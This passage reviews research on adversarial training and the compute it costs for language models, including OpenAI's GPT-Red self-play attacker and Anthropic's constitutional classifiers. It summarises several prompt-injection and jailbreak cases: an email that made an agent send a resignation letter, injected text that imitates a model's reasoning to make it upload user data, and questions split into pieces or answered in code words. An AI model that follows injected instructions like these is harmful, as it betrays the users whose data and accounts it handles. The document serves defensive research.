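CAT and MixAT already use LoRA, which saves memory, but the attack still runs through the full model. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, the July 2026 paper by He, Lin and colleagues, also reduces the attack's compute. They estimate that an attack with eight PGD steps takes about two-thirds of the compute of latent adversarial training.

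One method computes the attack on a smaller copy of the model and then applies the perturbation to the full model. It makes the copy by removing the 25% of feed-forward neurons with the lowest importance scores. To score a neuron, it multiplies the neuron's activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, then sums the absolute values over a small set of clean examples.

The choice of which neurons to remove strongly affects robustness. On Pythia-1.4B, training with the pruned copy used 20% fewer FLOPs per step, and GCG's success rate against the trained model rose from 26% to 33%. Removing 25% of the neurons at random instead gave a success rate of 95%, about the same as no defence. Removing half of the neurons by score gave 89%.

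The weight updates are also small. All the original weights stay frozen, and training changes only a low-rank correction to the activations *h* at one layer:

$$h\ \to\ h+R^{\top}(Wh+b-Rh)$$

Here *R* and *W* are matrices with few rows and *b* is a short list of numbers. The correction replaces the part of *h* that lies along a few directions with a learned value. It has to cover a window of tokens, because information from attacked tokens spreads to later ones. Correcting only the last token left GCG with a 61% success rate, and correcting the last 20 tokens reduced it to 26%.

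The paper tests classifiers built on language models. The table gives FLOPs per training step, in trillions, and the success rate of GCG attacks against classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, FLOPs | GCG | Qwen2.5 3B, FLOPs | GCG | Pythia 1.4B, FLOPs | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 3,750 | 58% | 331 | 35% | 162 | 19% |
| CAT | 185 | 8% | 76 | 35% | 32 | 19% |
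| Latent adversarial training | 167 | 2% | 66 | 10% | 29 | 14% |
| Sub-network method | 140 | 15% | 39 | 26% | 20 | 33% |

The method uses 29.6% fewer FLOPs per step on average than latent adversarial training of all the weights, with reductions ranging from 16% on Llama to 41% on Qwen. It trains 0.0118% of the parameters. Peak memory fell by 57% to 74% and time per step by 13% to 32%. For a laboratory with small GPUs, the lower memory use may matter more than the shorter steps.

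GCG succeeded between 2.4 and 7.5 times as often against models trained with their method as after latent adversarial training, a loss of robustness that He, Lin and colleagues describe as moderate. On Qwen, an attack that only tries random tokens succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 6% after latent adversarial training. They have not yet tested robustness on models that write open-ended answers. Unlike a classifier, which has only a few possible outputs, a chatbot can give a harmful answer in many ways.

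### Does robustness to embedding attacks carry over to real text?

Training on embedding perturbations clearly does more than refusal training. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAPO on Gemma without the attack, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 percentage points. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under GCG, but the reported *p*-value of 0.0075 implies that they used only four models, all versions of Gemma. CAT reduced the success rate of a separate attack on Phi-3-Mini from 100% to 0%.

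The film-review results support the same conclusion. Latent adversarial training resisted GCG better than R2D2 did on all three models, although R2D2 trains on GCG. More training rounds might have helped R2D2.

These results come with no guarantee. The perturbation radius is usually 5% to 10% of the average embedding length. Swapping one token for another probably moves the embedding much further, and a paraphrase changes the whole sentence. Most perturbed embeddings also do not correspond to any real token.

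CAT models do much worse in tests with varied attacks. In the *MixAT* comparison, 67.5% to 92.5% of requests, depending on the model, were broken by at least one attack. On Llama 3 8B, GCG succeeded on 7.5% of requests and PAIR on 70%.

Training on real text did not solve this problem by itself. GCG never broke the R2D2 model, but other attacks succeeded on 77.5% of requests, and the model trained only on paraphrases did equally badly. The variety of the training attacks seems to matter more than whether they are discrete. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that the attacks used in latent adversarial training provoke a narrow range of harmful responses, while real jailbreaks can also lead a model into role-play, hypothetical scenarios or code.

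Individual success rates are unreliable because most of these tests use only 40 requests and their settings differ. For the PAIR attack on the same public R2D2 model, Xhonneux and colleagues report a 60% success rate and *MixAT* reports 7.5%.

Attackers can also adapt to a defence and use more compute than these tests do. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) found that none of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks withstood strong attacks tailored to it, and that people attacking by hand succeeded in every scenario. MixAT's 15% comes from existing attacks not designed for MixAT, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

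## Whether frontier models can be adversarially trained

Developers of the largest language models probably have enough compute for adversarial training if they confine it to a late stage of training, but not if they run it throughout. Under the assumptions below, running it throughout adds 100 times as much compute as running it only in a late stage. Even in a late stage, the compute needed depends heavily on the attack, and one round of adversarial training rarely protects a model for long, because attackers find new methods.

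### The extra compute

Epoch AI lists the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, would account for somewhat less than this total. Epoch AI also estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so developers have probably trained larger models since.

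Running a ten-step PGD attack on every batch would multiply the total by 7.7, to about 3.9 × 10²⁷ FLOPs. At the GPU speed that Bartoldson and colleagues assumed for their estimate of 10³⁰ FLOPs, 25,000 GPUs would need 1.5 years for the standard run and 11.5 years for the adversarial one. At fivefold growth per year, the largest runs become 7.7 times as large in about 15 months. A developer who adversarially trained from the start would therefore get a model on the scale of the largest ones from 15 months earlier.

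There is also little reason to attack a language model during pre-training. Attacks try to break behaviours such as refusing harmful requests, which models mostly learn in post-training, the shorter stages that follow. Researchers have attacked web-scale image classifiers during pre-training, but they shrank the images to reduce compute, and text has no obvious equivalent.

If the adversarial stage would normally take a share *f* of pre-training compute, and the attack has a cost multiplier of *m*, the extra compute as a share of pre-training is

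$$f\,(m-1)$$

With *f* = 1% and *m* = 7.7, adversarial training adds 6.7% to the training compute. For a run the size of Grok 4, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which would take the same 25,000 GPUs about five weeks. The 1% is an assumption, and the true share may be much higher for models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. The table shows the added compute for different values of *f*, using the multipliers for text attacks with seven ordinary conversations per harmful prompt.

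| Attack | Cost multiplier | Extra compute, stage of 0.1% | Stage of 1% | Stage of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on token embeddings, 10 steps | 1.7 | 0.07% | 0.7% | 7% |
| PGD-10 on every text | 7.7 | 0.67% | 6.7% | 67% |
| GCG, 5 steps | 96 | 9.5% | 95% | 9.5 times pre-training |
| GCG, 500 steps | 9,500 | 9.5 times pre-training | 95 times | 950 times |

In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues call adversarial training at the scale of modern language models computationally infeasible, partly because of the search over tokens. The table supports this claim for full-strength GCG but not for attacks on embeddings, which would add less compute than many developers probably use on failed experiments.

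### Adversarial training at OpenAI

OpenAI repeatedly trains its models adversarially, which is the clearest evidence that a frontier developer has enough compute to do so. The training mainly targets prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for a user, such as a web page or an email. These attacks are more dangerous when the model can take actions as well as answer questions.

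OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes adversarial training of the agent built into Atlas, its web browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent. This model writes a prompt injection, a simulator runs the agent on it, and the model revises the injection after seeing the agent's reasoning and actions. One such attack was an email that made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained the agent on successful attacks, giving priority to those it failed against, and released the new version to all Atlas users. The company did not report how much compute this took.

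Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a much larger version. GPT-Red is an attacker that OpenAI trained by self-play, meaning that attacker and defenders learn against each other:

1. The program picks a task, a defender model, a place where the attacker may insert text and a goal, such as deleting files or sending a secret key to an outside address.
2. The attacker writes an attack, tests it on the defender and revises it, as often as its limit on queries allows.
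3. The attacker submits a final version. If it breaks the rules, for example by changing a part of the task that a real attacker could not reach, its reward is zero.
4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. The attacker's reward depends on whether the attack worked, and the defender's on whether it resisted and finished the original task.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

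As in PGD training, the program discards the intermediate attempts and trains the defender only on the final attack. For a rough estimate of the compute this might take, let one unit be a forward pass over the text, and suppose the attacker makes ten attempts. If writing each attack and running the defender on it each take about one unit, the search takes 20 units. Generating the defender's final response takes one more and the weight update three, so each training example takes 24 units instead of 4. This multiplier of 6 is close to that of PGD-10, but the estimate leaves out updates to the attacker's own weights, and the real number of attempts may be quite different.

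Wallace and colleagues say that training GPT-Red took compute on the same scale as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs in post-training, and call it the largest documented safety training run for a language model. OpenAI's public announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), also gives the compute only in relative terms. If one of those reinforcement learning runs takes 1% of pre-training compute, training GPT-Red added about 1%, and if it takes 10%, about 10%. A trained attacker can produce attacks for other models, so the developer can spread this compute over several uses. OpenAI used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6.

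The reported results are strong:

- In a copy of a public prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.
- An attack type that GPT-Red's early versions discovered worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol.
- On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of injections written directly into the chat, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as the best production model of four months earlier.
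- GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

The 0.05% figure needs the most caution. It measures GPT-5.6 against the attacker whose attacks it trained on, and image classifiers trained on FGSM also did very well against FGSM. A low failure rate per attempt can still be too high if attackers can try many times. If attempts were independent, about 1,400 of them would give an attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI ran all these tests itself.

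OpenAI also reports that the training left general capabilities unaffected and did not cause excessive refusals. By contrast, R2D2 and CAT made smaller open models refuse many harmless requests. The reward may explain part of the difference, because a defender that refuses everything resists every injection but never completes its task, so refusing is a poor strategy. Outside tests of usefulness would be better evidence than OpenAI's own report.

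### Whether attackers or defenders gain more from compute

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues ran the most direct test, in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They mainly studied classifiers, because a classifier's answer is clearly right or wrong. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion. The tasks included spotting spam, rating film reviews and judging whether a response was harmful.

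In each round of adversarial training, they ran GCG against the current model to make 200 attacked texts, added these to a pool, and trained on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and the clean data. They increased the attack from 8 to 64 steps during training. After five rounds, the attack's success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%, and more rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

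Using a millionth of pre-training compute on each text, GCG succeeded against about half of the spam examples before adversarial training. It succeeded against fewer than 10% after adversarial training that used only 0.001% of pre-training compute. For Grok 4, 0.001% of compute would be 5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, about 3.5 times what Bartoldson and colleagues used for their most robust CIFAR-10 classifier. This is good evidence that developers have enough compute to adversarially train frontier models, but only as classifiers facing a known type of attack.

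Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given robustness, but more FLOPs in total, because each round took more compute. Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. The GCG attack succeeded on almost all film reviews against the smallest Pythia model and on fewer than 20% against the largest, but on spam, one model was easier to fool than another one-fiftieth its size.

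Howe and colleagues then compared how fast the two sides' compute has to grow. Let *D* be the compute for adversarial training and *A* the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate on one text. For each model size, the relationship was roughly

$$A\propto D^{\,s},\qquad s<1$$

If *s* were 0.5, quadrupling the defender's compute would only double the compute the attacker needs. When both sides double their compute, the attacker gains. However, larger models were harder to attack for the same amount of training compute. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough model will take more compute than defending it, but nobody has tested this at frontier scale.

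The comparison is between growth rates, not total compute. Adversarial training happens once and protects every conversation, whereas *A* is the compute for a single text. An attacker who needs only one success may accept a large *A*, while someone who wants to attack millions of conversations may not. Training with attacks that need less compute could also help the defender. Howe and colleagues point out that GCG is less efficient than attacks on hidden activations, so training with the latter could change the slopes.

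In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues measured how hard models are to attack, and found that safety training can make one attack harder and another easier. They compared Qwen3 4B with a version that had additional reinforcement learning for safety. Each attack had ten attempts per request. One of the attacks, JailBroken, applies ready-made templates.

| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | JailBroken success | Trillion FLOPs for PAIR to reach 50% | Trillion FLOPs for JailBroken to reach 50% |
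|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 36% | 98% | 86% | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| With safety reinforcement learning | 67% | 75% | 83% | 44.8 | 24.5 |

The safety training increased the compute needed for the PAIR attack by 43% and for JailBroken by 16%, but it made GCG succeed almost twice as often. All these amounts of compute are tiny, since a modern GPU at full speed performs 45 trillion operations in a fraction of a second. The compute needed to break a model also varied by up to five times between categories of harm, so an average can hide a category that is still easy to attack.

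Later training can also undo earlier gains in robustness. In the Tulu 3 family, GCG succeeded on 31% of requests after the first stage of post-training, which trains on example answers. The rate rose to 52% after training on preferences between pairs of answers, and to 54% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. None of these stages was adversarial training. If later training also weakens the effects of adversarial training, a developer has to run adversarial training last or repeat it after each later stage.

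### New attacks and repeated rounds

The strongest argument that adversarial training takes too much compute is that the developer can never stop doing it. For an image classifier, the attack is precisely defined as a change of at most ε to each pixel. Prompt injection and jailbreaks have no such limit, and a model that resists one kind of text may fail against another.

Even in Howe and colleagues' simple setting, robustness depended on where the attack string appeared. Pythia models trained against GCG strings at the end of the text also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its string one token at a time. When the GCG string was moved to a position 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones lost more. When it was moved to the beginning, no model reliably kept its robustness.

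GPT-Red's training covers a wide range of tasks, goals and defenders, but the attacker may change only one tool response or one set of unprivileged files. The threat model therefore excludes an attacker who controls several web pages at once. GPT-Red still transferred to some unfamiliar settings. After practising on a simulation, it attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office, cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelled another customer's order.

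OpenAI's experience shows that adversarial training can quickly stop protecting models as attackers improve. Over six months, the company built a series of increasingly strong attackers and trained each new production model against them, starting with GPT-5.2 according to Wallace and colleagues and with GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. Yet GPT-Red, a stronger attacker, reliably broke every model up to GPT-5.5, including those that had trained against weaker attackers. The same may happen to GPT-5.6. OpenAI plans to keep training stronger attackers, and in its post on Atlas it said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

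Repeating adversarial training for each release raises the total compute. If a developer builds four successive releases on one pre-trained model and adversarially trains each at the 6.7% computed above, the total is about 27% of pre-training compute, which is still feasible. If the stage used 10% of pre-training compute instead of 1%, four rounds would take 2.7 times as much compute as pre-training, which few developers would accept. A more efficient attack would reduce the total, as would reusing one trained attacker over several releases.

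Bartoldson and colleagues are concerned that making large general-purpose models robust may be impractical or impossible, because adversarial training has not solved even CIFAR-10. The comparison is imperfect because CIFAR-10 benchmarks count every image that an unrestricted search can break, while a language model's developer may be satisfied if attacks become slow, expensive and easy to notice. The compute now available is not enough to meet the CIFAR-10 standard, but the OpenAI results suggest that a late-stage adversarial training run already helps to meet the developer's.

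### Classifiers and longer reasoning

A developer could use the same compute to check conversations instead of changing the model. Anthropic trains separate classifiers to block harmful requests and answers, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased the compute for running the model by 23.7% and the share of ordinary conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points.

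*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two weaknesses in that version. Attackers could split a harmful question into harmless-looking pieces and have the model reassemble it, or make the model answer in code words that the output classifier did not understand. The new system therefore judges each answer together with its question. This took about 50% more compute, so the paper introduces two changes to reduce the compute.

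They first put a small classifier in front of the large one. It screens every conversation and passes on about 10%, so it can raise many false alarms without causing refusals. They later replaced it with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of activations that the language model has already computed to write its answer. Like Free training, the probe reuses computation that would otherwise be discarded. The second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier.

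The table shows each system's estimated compute as a percentage of the compute for running the guarded model. The estimates come from applying the reported ratios to the original 23.7%, and they are rough because the systems guarded different models.

| System | Compute relative to first version | Estimated share of running the model | Serious weaknesses per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
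| First version | 1 | 23.7% | 18.7 |
| Question and answer judged together | 1.5 | 36% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then large one | 0.28 | 7% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | under 0.04 | under 1% | lowest of the four |

The middle two rates rest on only two and five discoveries, too few for the difference between them to be meaningful. The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, and in more than 1,700 hours of testing nobody found a jailbreak that produced fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. Some of the earlier attacks also made the model much less useful to the attacker. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%.

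Classifiers use compute on every answer, while adversarial training uses it once per model. If the adversarial stage adds 6.7% of pre-training compute, the first classifier system would use more than that once answering users had taken about 28% as much compute as pre-training, and the final system only once it had taken more than seven times as much. On compute alone, the newest classifiers are therefore hard to beat for the topics they cover.

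Classifiers cover less than adversarial training, however. A classifier for weapons questions can learn to recognize dangerous chemistry, but an instruction to send a file to an outside address may be what the user wants or may come from an attacker's email. Telling the two apart requires knowing who wrote the instruction and what the user asked for. The model doing the task has that information, so adversarial training is better suited to prompt injection than a simple filter is.

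Compute can also be used for longer reasoning before each answer. Howe and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zaremba and colleagues which suggests that more compute at answer time can reliably improve robustness. This takes a lot of compute at scale, since doubling the text a model generates roughly doubles the compute needed, while the newest classifiers add only about 1%. Attackers can also use more compute. Wallace and colleagues showed that an attacker who tests and revises one attack over many queries succeeds more often than one who sends the same number of separate attempts, and the gap widens with more queries.

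Attackers can also target a model's reasoning. The type of attack that once worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time hides text in a search result that imitates the model's own reasoning. The text cites an invented policy that requires the model to upload the user's data. GPT-5.1 mistook this text for its own earlier reasoning and followed it. Extra reasoning would not necessarily have helped, because the model was starting from a false premise. GPT-5.6 learned to ignore such text by training on examples of it.
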